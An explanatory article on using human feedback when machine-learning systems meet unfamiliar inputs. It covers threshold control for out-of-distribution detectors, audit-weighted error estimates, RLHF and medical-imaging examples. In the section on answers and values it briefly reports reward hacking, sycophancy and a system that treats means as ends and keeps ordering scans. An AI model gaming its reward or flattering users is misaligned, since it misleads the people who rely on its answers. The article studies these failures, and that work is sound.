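# Human feedback for AI systems that meet unknown inputs, and how it can depart from human values

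## What is an unknown input, and what can a person tell the system about it?

A machine-learning system learns from a set of examples, called its training data, and is then used on new inputs. Some of these inputs are unlike the training data, and the system can fail on them without any outward sign. One remedy is for a person to label the unusual input, correct the system's answer, take over the decision, or pick the better of two answers. The system then adjusts to this feedback. Two research fields deal with this remedy. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs unlike the training data. AI alignment, which relies heavily on human feedback, tries to make systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

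A classifier receives a brain scan and returns either "healthy" or "Alzheimer's disease". *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses this case to illustrate its method. If the hospital buys a new scanner, and the images have different contrast and noise but the patients have the same two conditions as before, this is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. If a scan shows a tumour, it belongs to a novel category, and neither of the classifier's answers is correct.

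Both scans are unknown inputs, which papers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Familiar inputs, called in-distribution (ID), come from the same distribution as the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y | x) unchanged, where x is the input and y is its label. It defines "semantic shift", the usual name for the arrival of novel categories, as a change in P(y | x). Both shifts can occur together, as when the new machine scans a tumour. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams that contain both shifts and finds that existing detectors perform worse on them.

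Researchers disagree about what a system should do with a covariate shift. According to *ClusterMine* (2025), an ideal detector reacts to novel categories but not to new conditions, since under new conditions a correct label still exists and a good classifier should find it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead count skin photographs with ink marks as inputs to detect, because the marks degrade the classifier's performance. The right policy for the new scanner depends on how well the classifier still works with it, which can be measured.

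Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained networks to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on scans from one manufacturer, then tested them on scans from two others. In one dataset, their best network fell from 85% accuracy to 71% when trained on Philips scans and from 88% to 79% when trained on Siemens scans. The GE-trained version stayed at 86%, but that result may not generalize, since in a second dataset the GE-trained network dropped from 89% to 80%. A standard statistical correction for scanner differences mostly didn't help.

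### Why the classifier can be confident and wrong

The classifier's confidence may not fall along with its accuracy, which would make the lower accuracy matter more. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review, reports that calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) often degrades under shift even where accuracy holds up. The review also finds that studies in this area seldom report calibration.

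For the tumour scan, part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A typical classifier computes a raw number z for each category and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The probabilities cover only the categories in the training data, so "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" always add up to one and nothing remains for "neither". Confidence depends only on the gap between the raw numbers. A gap of 3 gives 95% confidence, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Training does little to keep the gap small on strange inputs, because it aims to separate the known categories. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how, as a result, examples of an unknown category land in the region of a known one.

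Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, and an input moved away from the training data along a straight line eventually enters a last piece and stays there. From then on, the gap between the highest category score and the others typically grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this almost always happens. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a "none of these" category prevents this unlimited growth. But pixel values have a limited range, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,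 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, so a real image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem gives a reason to expect confident errors, but it can't predict a network's confidence on a particular tumour scan.

With the new scanner, the problem is more likely to be the features the network learned. Tamang and colleagues note that networks often learn features that go with the label in the training data but have no stable link to it elsewhere. Scanners do leave traces that a network can use. In three of their four datasets, Kushol and colleagues trained networks to identify the manufacturer from the scan with more than 98% accuracy.

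### Scores, thresholds and a confusing word

Since the classifier's own answer gives no reliable warning, designers add a detector. It computes a score for each input, where a higher score means more familiar, and compares the score with a threshold. Above the threshold the system handles the input itself; otherwise it treats the input as unknown. (Zhu and colleagues call the score a measure of "otherness", which suggests the reverse, yet they too accept high-scoring inputs as familiar.) With g(x) for the score and λ for the threshold, Vishwakarma and colleagues define two rates:

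TPR(λ) = share of familiar inputs with g(x) > λ

FPR(λ) = share of unknown inputs with g(x) > λ

TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. "Positive" here means that the system accepted an input as familiar, not that a test found a disease, as it usually means in a hospital. A false positive is a tumour scan that the system labels "healthy" or "Alzheimer's" without flagging it for review. A false negative is an ordinary scan that the system flags as unfamiliar, which takes up a doctor's time.

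Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and call the FPR at that point FPR95. Suppose that familiar scores follow a bell curve around 4 and unknown scores one around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. FPR95 is then about 1%. If the familiar curve is centered on 1 instead, FPR95 is 74%. Real detectors can be closer to the second case. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite rates from 60% to 96% on a public benchmark. Rates are also high in a newer test where the familiar images themselves appear under changed conditions. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports false positive rates from 79% to 98% for fourteen existing detectors in this test, and 56% for the best variant of its own method.

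In a hospital, the effect of an FPR95 of 60% depends on how rare the unknown inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 scans showed tumours, the system would accept 6 of those 10 and send the other 4 to a doctor, along with about 50 ordinary scans.

Another common measure, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Anthony and colleagues used it to show that a detector's scores do not always match how strange an input looks to a person. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one widely used detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink marks than on black ones, although black looks less like a lesion. Most of the 40 detection methods did worse when the mark's colour differed from that of the region the classifier had learned to examine.

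### The loop, and what fits through it

A detector only finds candidates. To learn anything about them the system needs a person, and schemes that use one broadly follow the same loop:

1. The system flags an input, usually because its score falls below the threshold.
2. The system sends the input to a person. This is a referral.
3. The person answers, with a label, a correction or a decision.
4. The system updates its threshold, its classifier or its way of acting.
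5. The system acts on the next inputs, and its new settings affect which of them people will see.

Designs differ most in how the system updates. In the system of Vishwakarma and colleagues, only the threshold changes. It starts so high that an expert sees every scan, and it comes down as labels accumulate. The algorithm records each expert label as either "familiar" or "unknown", so a radiologist who recognises a tumour can tell it only that the scan was neither of the two known kinds. In the cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe, the system groups rejected inputs, forms new categories from them and extends the classifier. A lung-disease model from before 2020 could gain a category for COVID-19 this way.

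The loop has a gap at the start. An unknown input with a high score raises no flag, nobody looks at it, and the system learns nothing from its mistake. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore request human labels for a small random share of the accepted inputs as well. Such audit labels are the only view that their system gets of its own false positives. (There are many other ways of choosing what to refer, and they differ a good deal in cost.)

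What a person can tell the system depends on the form of the feedback. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), defines feedback as information given to an AI system to align it with human intent, and sorts it into labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons.

A label gives the system the right answer for an input. It is unambiguous, and easy to use if the system has a category for that answer or can add one. Without such a category, the system cannot record a radiologist's label of "tumour" for a strange scan. The label also leaves out the radiologist's reasons, so the system may associate "tumour" with the wrong feature, perhaps the contrast of images from a new machine.

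A reward is a score for a single output. Giving −1 to the answer "healthy" tells the system that the answer was wrong, but not what the right answer was. The advantage of rewards is that nobody has to know the best behaviour beforehand, since the system can search for it by trial and error. Ji and colleagues point out that people struggle to score outputs consistently, and that a flawed scoring rule can lead to reward hacking, where the system gets a high score without doing what the designer intended.

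In a demonstration, an expert does the task while the system records it. For example, a radiologist might order a second scan with a contrast agent, measure a mass and call a neurosurgeon. Demonstrations convey more than any other form of feedback about how to proceed when the usual answers fail. But one recording does not show which steps were essential, and an expert who has also never seen the condition has little to demonstrate.

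In a comparison, a person says which of two outputs is better. People can do this quickly, even when they could not produce a good output themselves. But a comparison does not record how much better one output is. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which action A always yields 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins most comparisons, even though B yields 4 on average. There is a worse problem with the tumour scan. If the two outputs are "healthy" and "Alzheimer's", then unless the form lets the radiologist reject both, she has to choose between two wrong answers, and the system will learn from her choice.

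### A chat assistant that learns from comparisons

Comparisons nevertheless became central to training chat assistants, which are language models that answer users in ordinary text. Assistants also meet unknown inputs, such as a question about a law passed after their training. Labels suit this work poorly because an assistant doesn't choose from a short list of categories, and a question can have many acceptable answers. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, adds that people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

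The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A starting model produces several answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which they prefer. These choices cover only a small part of what the model might write, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's preferences and score any answer. They then train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

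To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r(x, y) is the reward of an answer, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

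The formula assumes that a single hidden reward explains everyone's choices. If 73% of raters prefer one answer to another, it gives the preferred answer a reward 1 point higher, whether all raters lean slightly towards it or 27% firmly object to it.

In the last stage, developers adjust the assistant to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The assistant in training is π, and π₀ is the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that π gives. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. To compute it, take the probability that π gives an answer, divide it by the probability that π₀ gives the same answer, take the logarithm, and average over the answers of π. The result is zero if nothing has changed. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average. The number β sets how strongly moving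 away from π₀ is penalized, so a large β keeps the assistant close to where it started and a small one lets it move further to increase the reward.

RLHF uses the penalty because the reward model is also a trained network with its own unknown inputs. It learned from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores for very different answers are guesses. The penalty limits the damage from those guesses by keeping the trained model close to the starting model. It doesn't correct errors in the comparisons. Basic RLHF also has no step for flagging unknown inputs, so the response to a strange prompt depends on how the reward model's training happens to generalize.

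### Answers, wants and values

Suppose a rater compares two replies about combining two medicines. One is fluent and reassuring, and the other is cautious and correct. The rater has a minute and clicks on the fluent one, and the reward model receives only that click. But she wants a correct reply, and with an hour and a reference book she would have clicked on the other. The patient who will act on the advice may also care about something the rater never considered, such as staying alert enough to drive.

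Even a careful answer can mislead the system about what the person wants. People often favour something because it leads to something else, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses what happens when a system cannot tell the two apart. In the paper's worked example, the human rates situations by what they lead to, and even a slight tendency to treat these ratings as a measure of what is good in itself produces severely misaligned behaviour. For example, a radiologist might approve further scans to reach a diagnosis, but a system that learned to value the scans themselves would go on ordering them.

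It is harder to get from one person's wants to the values of everyone affected. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review 172 papers and describe alignment as an ongoing process, in which abstract values need interpreting in each context and different groups make conflicting demands. A workable definition of human values is what the people affected would want if they were informed and had reflected on it. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to check feedback against better feedback, from experts with more time or from patients who have seen how things turned out.

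A system can learn its feedback perfectly and still act badly. Ji and colleagues call this feedback-induced misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from human values because of errors or gaps in the feedback the system learned from. They trace it to two sources. One is the human feedback, since raters make mistakes, differ in background, sometimes mislead on purpose and struggle with tasks that are hard to judge. The other is the reward model, which may capture only part of what the raters meant or represent a diverse society with a single score. A well-known example is sycophancy, where an assistant flatters users or agrees with them instead of being accurate.

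A classifier makes an ordinary error if it labels a tumour scan "healthy" before anyone has reviewed a scan of that kind. If tired radiologists then mark a series of tumour scans from the new machine as "Alzheimer's", and the system lowers its threshold and stops referring such scans for review, the misalignment is feedback-induced. It is also harder to notice, because the system's outputs now match the experts' labels in its records.

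## How does a system decide which inputs to show to a person?

The choice of threshold largely decides which inputs people see. Designers usually set it using only familiar inputs, because before deployment they have many of these and few examples of the unknown inputs to come. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs limits how many of them the system refers to people needlessly, but it doesn't limit the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts as familiar. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute the false positive rates of 60% to 96% on a standard benchmark to this practice. Collecting a few unknown inputs in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because the next kind to arrive may score differently.

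Their alternative is to fix a limit α on the FPR, such as 5%, and look for the lowest threshold that respects it:

λ* = the smallest λ with FPR(λ) ≤ α

A lower threshold lets the system accept more familiar inputs, so λ* is also the permitted threshold with the fewest referrals. It depends only on the scores of unknown inputs, so if tumours become rarer or ordinary scans start to score lower, the doctors' workload changes but λ* stays the same. But estimating the FPR requires labelled unknown inputs, and the system starts with none.

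### Can a detector label its own inputs?

A detector can avoid asking people by learning from its own guesses. It keeps a store of inputs that looked unknown and scores new inputs partly by their resemblance to that store. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. When no unknown inputs arrive for a while, the detector still adds the strangest-looking familiar ones. Similar familiar inputs then look unknown, and the detector adds those too. In test streams where unknown inputs came in bursts and made up 10% or less of the total, familiar inputs eventually made up more than 90% of the store. AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector left unchanged.

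A stricter entry test, which compares candidates with a fixed reference set instead of the growing store, stopped this spiral. Another of Balachandran's results is harder to get around. Suppose a hospital begins to receive more scans with odd contrast. The scanner may be ageing, or patients may be arriving with a disease that looks just like odd contrast to the detector. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases, so a rule that works without labels has to respond identically. If the rule may flag at most a share α of familiar inputs when the scanner is ageing, then in the other case, where a share π of the inputs is unknown, it can catch at most

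α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the unknown inputs. For α = 10% and π = 5%, this comes to 69%. The formula describes a worst case, in which unknown inputs score exactly like the most unusual familiar ones, and the paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. Still, the argument is simple, and it gives a good reason to involve a radiologist, who can read the scans and tell an old scanner from a new disease.

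### Lowering the threshold step by step

The algorithm of Vishwakarma and colleagues works as follows.

1. The threshold starts at infinity, so an expert labels every input.
2. When an input scores at or below the current threshold, the expert labels it. When it scores above, the system accepts it, but still requests an audit label with probability p (20% in the experiments).
3. The system uses the labels so far to estimate the FPR at each of many candidate thresholds.
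4. It moves to the lowest candidate at which the estimated FPR plus a confidence margin is no more than α. If no candidate qualifies, the expert goes on labelling everything.

The estimate has to be corrected because the expert sees all the low-scoring inputs but only a fraction of the high-scoring ones. Suppose 1,000 unknown inputs have arrived and 50 of them scored above the threshold, so the true FPR is 5%. With p = 20%, audits find about 10 of those 50. A plain count would give 10 out of 960, or about 1%, and the system would wrongly lower its threshold. The algorithm therefore gives each unknown input found by an audit a weight of 1/p, which is 5 here. The 10 audited inputs then count as 50, and the estimate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

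Every unknown input counts once on average, whatever its score, so the estimate is unbiased. If an input scores below the threshold, the expert always sees it, and it has weight 1. If it scores above, the expert sees it with probability p, and it has weight 1/p if seen and 0 otherwise, which averages p × 1/p = 1. Earlier labels affect the threshold, and so which inputs the expert sees. The average weight is still 1 because the threshold is set before each new input arrives and each audit is a new random draw.

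There is a small gap between this argument and a working system. Vishwakarma and colleagues divide by the number of unknown inputs, which nobody knows exactly, since most of the accepted ones never get a label. A follow-up by Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

estimated FPR(λ) = (total weight of unknown inputs scoring above λ) / (total weight of all unknown inputs found)

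The system can compute both totals, and the ratio approaches the true FPR as labels accumulate.

An estimate that is right on average will sometimes be too low, and the algorithm is good at finding those occasions. It checks many thresholds after every label and picks the lowest one that passes, which favours thresholds with lucky estimates. In the experiments, a version without a margin exceeded the FPR limit. The margin has to hold for all candidate thresholds and all times at once, and the one in the proof is

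ψ = √( (3c/N) · [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] )

Here N is the number of unknown inputs found so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The factor c equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the N inputs that came from audits. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many unknown inputs. Rare audits save labour but widen the margin, because each unknown input they find gets a large weight. At p = 20%, an unknown input found by an audit adds 25 times as much to c as one found by referral.

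### What the theorem promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR stays at or below α at all times after the system has found a minimum number of unknown inputs. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average. The theorem also bounds the wait before the system may accept any input. Apart from slowly changing terms, this wait grows in proportion to 1/(γα²), where γ is the share of unknown inputs in the stream.

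The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed mixture of familiar and unknown inputs, and that extreme scores are about as rare as under a bell curve. It also assumes that the expert's labels are correct.

On simulated scores with α = 5%, the system had to see 1,770 inputs before it could accept any when 20% of inputs were unknown, and 14,167 when 2.5% were unknown. At 50 scans a day, the expert would have to read every scan for more than nine months in the second case. Both waits correspond to about 354 unknown inputs, so the delay comes from finding enough examples of what the system should reject. Getting close to the best threshold took even longer, and with 2.5% unknown, the FPR came within one percentage point of the limit after about 93,000 inputs on average.

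These waits come from using a smaller margin than the one in the proof. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the proven constants too pessimistic, so they tuned smaller ones on simulated coin tosses until the observed failure rate fell below 5%. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the δ of 20% used in the experiments, the proven margin would fall to 5% only after about 17,000 unknown inputs. If 2.5% of scans were unknown, a hospital would need about 680,000 scans to find that many. A δ of 20% would still leave a one-in-five chance that the FPR exceeds the limit at some point. The tuned version kept the FPR under 5% in the stable experiments on simulated and real image data. This is decent evidence that it works in similar conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

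### What a 5% limit costs

Suppose 700 of 1,000 inputs are familiar and 300 are unknown. Scores for the familiar inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 4, and scores for the unknown inputs follow one with a mean of 2.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

The usual 95% rule sets the threshold at 2.36. The system then refers 168 inputs to a person, which is an easy workload, but it accepts 167 of the 300 unknown inputs (56%).

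Holding the FPR to 5% requires raising the threshold to 4.14. The system then accepts only 15 unknown inputs, but it refers 390 familiar ones, and a person has to look at 675 of the 1,000 inputs, or 68%. Auditing 20% of the rest adds 65, for a total of 740. A hospital that bought the system to save its radiologists' time would still need them to read about three in four scans.

The system has to send so many inputs to a person because the two curves overlap. If the scores for unknown inputs centred on 0 instead, it could meet the same 5% limit by sending only 29% of inputs, nearly all of them unknown. The threshold algorithm can find the right threshold for a given pair of curves, but it can't reduce their overlap.

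The limit also matters a lot. Yamada and colleagues varied it in a simulation with 100,000 inputs, 20% of them unknown, using a version of the algorithm that also updates the score.

| FPR limit | Inputs seen before the system accepts any | Familiar inputs accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 50% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87% |
| 10% | 672 | 94% |
| 20% | 209 | 98% |

Designers of medical systems might instinctively ask for 1%. At that level in this simulation, a person labelled everything for the first two-thirds of the run, and even after that the system sent half of the ordinary cases to review.

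The audit rate made much less difference to accuracy. Raising p from 5% to 40% increased the total number of labels from about 36,000 to 60,000 but changed the share of familiar inputs accepted by less than one percentage point. Infrequent audits seem to be enough as long as the unknown inputs stay the same.

### When the unknown inputs change

Unknown inputs often change over time, which can push the false positive rate (FPR) above its limit without warning. If the new kind scores higher than the old, more of it passes the threshold, but thousands of older labels keep pulling the estimated FPR towards its former value.

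Vishwakarma and colleagues respond by estimating the FPR from only the most recent unknown inputs. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds α, this signals a change, and the system can discard its labels and send every input to the expert again. With a shorter memory, the system detects changes sooner, but the margin can't shrink as far, so the system has to refer more familiar inputs indefinitely. In their simulations, a memory of 10,000 unknown inputs was a better compromise than one of 5,000. With either memory, the system can mistake a new kind of input for a familiar one for some time before enough audits reveal the error.

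*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that does not assume a stable stream of inputs. It uses the same arrangement of full review below a threshold and random checks above it, but controls a different quantity, the share of all the AI system's errors that nobody reviews. This also covers confident mistakes on familiar inputs, and is arguably closer to what a hospital cares about.

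Their simplest rule moves the threshold only when a reviewer finds an error. An error found below the threshold suggests that the threshold is working, so the rule lowers it by a small step proportional to α. When a random check finds an error above the threshold, the rule raises the threshold by a step proportional to (1 − p − α)/p. With p = 20% and α = 5%, the upward step is 75 times as large as the downward one. The steps balance when 5% of all errors escape review.

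Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of escaped errors differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/p) / n

where η sets the size of the steps and n is the expected number of errors so far. Nothing in the proof requires the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, and they may even react to earlier reviews. With η = 0.05 and p = 20%, the bound is 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 errors. After 100 errors it is 25 points, which is of no practical use, and the paper itself warns that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare.

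The guarantee also concerns the expected total of errors over the whole run. A system could let many errors through just after a new disease appears and still meet the guarantee by being extra cautious later. This may be fine for a spam filter, but with brain scans, the later caution does not help the patients scanned earlier. A designer who expects sudden changes would therefore probably want the alarm and restart as well.

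### An expert who is sometimes wrong

All these guarantees also depend on correct labels. Gibbs and colleagues assume that a reviewer always corrects an error, and Yamada and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. They expect specialists to label inputs in safety-critical uses, but specialists make mistakes too, and the effect on the FPR depends on which mistakes they make.

Suppose again that 1,000 unknown inputs have arrived, and that 70 of them scored above the threshold. The true FPR is 7%, over the 5% limit. These 70 are the unknown inputs that look most familiar to the detector, and a person may find them difficult too. If the expert labels 30% of them "familiar", then after weighting only 49 count as unknown. The system computes

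49 / (930 + 49) = 5.0%

and has no reason to raise its threshold. More generally, if the expert mislabels a share m of the unknown inputs above the threshold and none below it, an estimate of α corresponds to a true FPR of

α / (1 − m + mα)

With α = 5%, the true FPR is 5.5% when m is 10%, 9.5% when m is 50%, and 21% when m is 80%. An expert could well have an error rate m of 80% on a rare disease that few radiologists have seen and that closely resembles a common one.

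When the recorded false positive rate (FPR) is lower than the true one, collecting more labels makes the problem worse. Early on, the margin around the recorded rate is wide and may cover the error. As labels accumulate, the margin shrinks around the wrong rate, and the system lowers the threshold until the recorded FPR is 5% and the true FPR is 7%.

A different pattern of mistakes can leave the estimate correct. If the expert misses 30% of unknown inputs at every score, the system records 49 unknown inputs above the threshold and 651 below. The errors cancel, so the estimate is 49/700, or exactly 7%, but the system needs longer to collect its examples. Labelling familiar inputs "unknown" makes the system too cautious. In the example with 700 familiar and 300 unknown inputs, an expert who mislabels 2% of the familiar ones would push the estimate from 5% to 6.7%, and the threshold would rise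 unnecessarily.

A hospital that wants to trust the 5% limit needs to know how often its experts miss unknown inputs that look ordinary. The experts' overall accuracy won't show this, because such inputs are a small part of what they read, and fatigue may change the rate from hour to hour.

Random checks of the labels can also help with this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses them in tests before release, where an imperfect labeller, such as a language model, marks the failures. The method gets correct labels for a random share of cases and uses them to account for the labeller's mistakes. Every true failure must have some minimum chance of being checked, including those the labeller missed. In one comparison, a version of this method needed 896 correct labels on average, compared with 3,045 for a procedure that used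 only correct labels. Another version needed 3,297, so whether the method saves labels depends on its design.

For the brain scans, the equivalent would be a follow-up examination or a panel reading for a random share of the audited scans that the first radiologist called ordinary. If the panel reread one in five of these scans, each missed tumour it found would get a weight of five, multiplied by the weight of five from the original audit. This could restore the estimate if the panel's readings were correct, but the combined weight of 25 would make the estimate much noisier.

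### Teaching the detector a better score

If overlapping scores are the main problem, the labels might help more by improving the score. ASAT ("adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold") uses them to adjust both the score and the threshold. It leaves the image classifier unchanged, although one could also train the classifier on the new labels. A small two-layer network computes the new score from the classifier's internal features.

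Yamada and colleagues train this network to make

estimated TPR − 1.5 × estimated FPR

as large as possible. Counting inputs above and below a threshold gives training no gradient to follow, so they replace the hard cut-off with a steep smooth curve. In the stable experiments, training runs again after every 100 new unknown inputs at first, and after every 500 and later 1,000 once the score has settled. The system adopts a new score only if it accepts clearly more familiar inputs than the old one. Training also produces a threshold, but nothing forces that threshold to respect the FPR limit, so the system discards it and finds another with the weighted estimate and margin.

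The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, as the familiar data, and photographs from other collections as the unknown data. ASAT started from the energy score, a common detector score computed from the classifier's raw outputs. It eventually improved TPR by over 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone, while keeping FPR below 5%. An ordinary classifier trained to separate familiar from unknown inputs, with no control on its threshold, had an FPR well over the 5% limit.

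ASAT's improvement takes time. Its guarantee must cover every score it adopts, which requires a wider margin, so it starts accepting inputs later than the simpler method with a fixed score. ASAT also adapts to the unknown inputs it has already received. When the unknown images switched from photographs of places to the objects and animals of CIFAR-100, it at first exceeded the FPR limit by more than the fixed-score method did, but it recovered quickly and then accepted more of the familiar inputs.

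The proof covers a more careful procedure than the one in these experiments, in which the system sets the threshold for a new score using only labels collected after it trained that score. The experiments reused the training labels, which can make a score look better than it is, and again relied on a tuned margin. Yamada and colleagues say they don't yet understand why reusing the labels works so well.

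### Reviewing only 5% of the inputs

Both the original algorithm and ASAT fix the error rate and let the workload vary as needed. Many hospitals instead have limited hours for review. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this constraint and allows physicians to review at most 5% of a stream of medical images.

Reviewing the strangest inputs would achieve little by itself on such a budget. In the example where 30% of inputs are unknown, a person who reviews 50 of 1,000 inputs would see at most 50 of the 300 unknown ones. Any large gain has to come from applying each answer to later inputs, as CHILD does.

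CHILD computes a boundary from all scores so far with Otsu's method, a standard technique that splits numbers into a low and a high group so that the group averages are as far apart as possible, taking group sizes into account. It then requests reviews for inputs in a narrow interval just above this boundary until the budget runs out. The interval is as wide as the distance between the lowest score so far and the score that cuts off the lowest 1%. It extends only upwards because the system would otherwise mistakenly accept unknown inputs just above the boundary.

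The physician gives a diagnosis, or says whether the case falls within the system's intended use, and CHILD converts the answer to "familiar" or "unknown". It stores the image's features in one of two caches. For each later image, it finds the most similar case in each cache and adjusts the detector's score s:

new score = s + 0.08 × (similarity to nearest familiar case − similarity to nearest unknown case + H)

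H is zero if the closest reviewed case has a similarity below 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At or above 0.8, H is +1 if that case is familiar and −1 if it is unknown. An image with similarity 0.9 to a reviewed unknown case and 0.6 to a familiar one would lose 0.08 × 1.3, or about 0.10. With similarities of 0.7 and 0.6, it would lose 0.008. No network needs retraining, so a single review can affect the next image.

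Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on four medical benchmarks, two with skin images and two with tissue slides. They added it to OODD, a detector that adapts without human labels. With the 5% budget, the average FPR95 fell from 72.63% to 60.26%, and the average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 81.85%.

The averages combine very different results. FPR95 fell from 51% to 22% on NCT-CRC, a set of bowel tissue images, and from 85% to 68% on the skin benchmark ISIC-4. It fell by two points or less on the other two benchmarks. Reviewed cases presumably help most when later unknown images closely resemble earlier ones, but the study doesn't test this directly.

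Most of CHILD's gain came from how it used the physicians' answers rather than from which images it chose to show them. When physicians reviewed random images and the system used only the milder similarity adjustment, the average FPR95 was 71.00%. With the whole adjustment, including H, and images still chosen at random, it was 62.52%, only about two points behind CHILD, and the result on the bowel tissue images was better than CHILD's. Random choice did clearly worse on one of the skin benchmarks, so the interval has some use, but the evidence for it is mixed.

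The experiments used the benchmarks' labels instead of answers from physicians, so every review was correct by construction. A physician's mistake could matter more here than in the threshold algorithm, because a tumour stored as "familiar" would raise the score of every later image that closely resembles it.

An FPR95 of 60% is still high. CHILD doesn't guarantee a limit on this figure and can't measure it during use, because it never requests reviews for images that score far above the boundary. To measure it, a hospital would have to set aside part of the 5% for random audits of accepted images, which would leave fewer reviews for the caches.

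## How do a few human labels teach a model to handle unknown inputs?

The threshold algorithm of Vishwakarma and colleagues uses labels to decide which inputs a system accepts, and CHILD uses them to adjust the scores of similar inputs. Neither retrains the classifier. If healthy brains look odd on scans from a new machine, these methods can change how many of the scans go to a doctor, but they don't improve the system's own diagnoses.

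Retraining on human labels can teach a system to widen a known category or to reject inputs that fit none. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten categories, one of which is "dog". If a person labels a very grainy photograph "dog", the classifier can learn that the category includes grainy dogs. If the person then labels a close-up of knitted wool "none of these", a detector can learn to reject such images.

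Bai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, try to teach both lessons with about a thousand labels. They start from the unlabelled inputs that a system receives in use, and treat them as a mixture:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_covariate + π_s · P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of inputs with a covariate shift, such as the grainy dog, and π_s is the share from novel categories, such as the wool. The rest are familiar. In the main experiments π_c is 50% and π_s is 10%. The inputs aren't marked by group, but the system can select k of them for a person to label.

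### Choosing the images to label

The classifier has already learned from thousands of ordinary photographs, so another ordinary one would add little. Bai and colleagues use gradients to find unusual ones. During training, a loss function measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct one, and the gradient lists how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. Computing a gradient requires a label, which the new images lack, so the method uses the classifier's own prediction instead.

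1. Train the classifier on the labelled familiar images and compute their average gradient, ḡ.
2. For each unlabelled image i, compute the gradient gᵢ for the predicted category and subtract the average, which gives the deviation dᵢ = gᵢ − ḡ.
3. Find the direction v along which the deviations are largest overall. This is the vector of length 1 that maximises the sum of ⟨dᵢ, v⟩² over all unlabelled images, also known as the top singular vector of the matrix of deviations.
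4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ⟨dᵢ, v⟩².

The product ⟨dᵢ, v⟩ measures how far the deviation extends along v. A high τ means the image is unusual, while a high detector score means it is familiar.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and three images have deviations (0.1, 0.1), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The direction v is almost (1, 0), so the scores are about 0.01, 4 and 4. Squaring matters because the last two deviations would otherwise cancel out in an average. It also gives them the same score, although they point in opposite directions. One could be the grainy dog and the other the wool, and τ would not separate them, so the method needs human labels.

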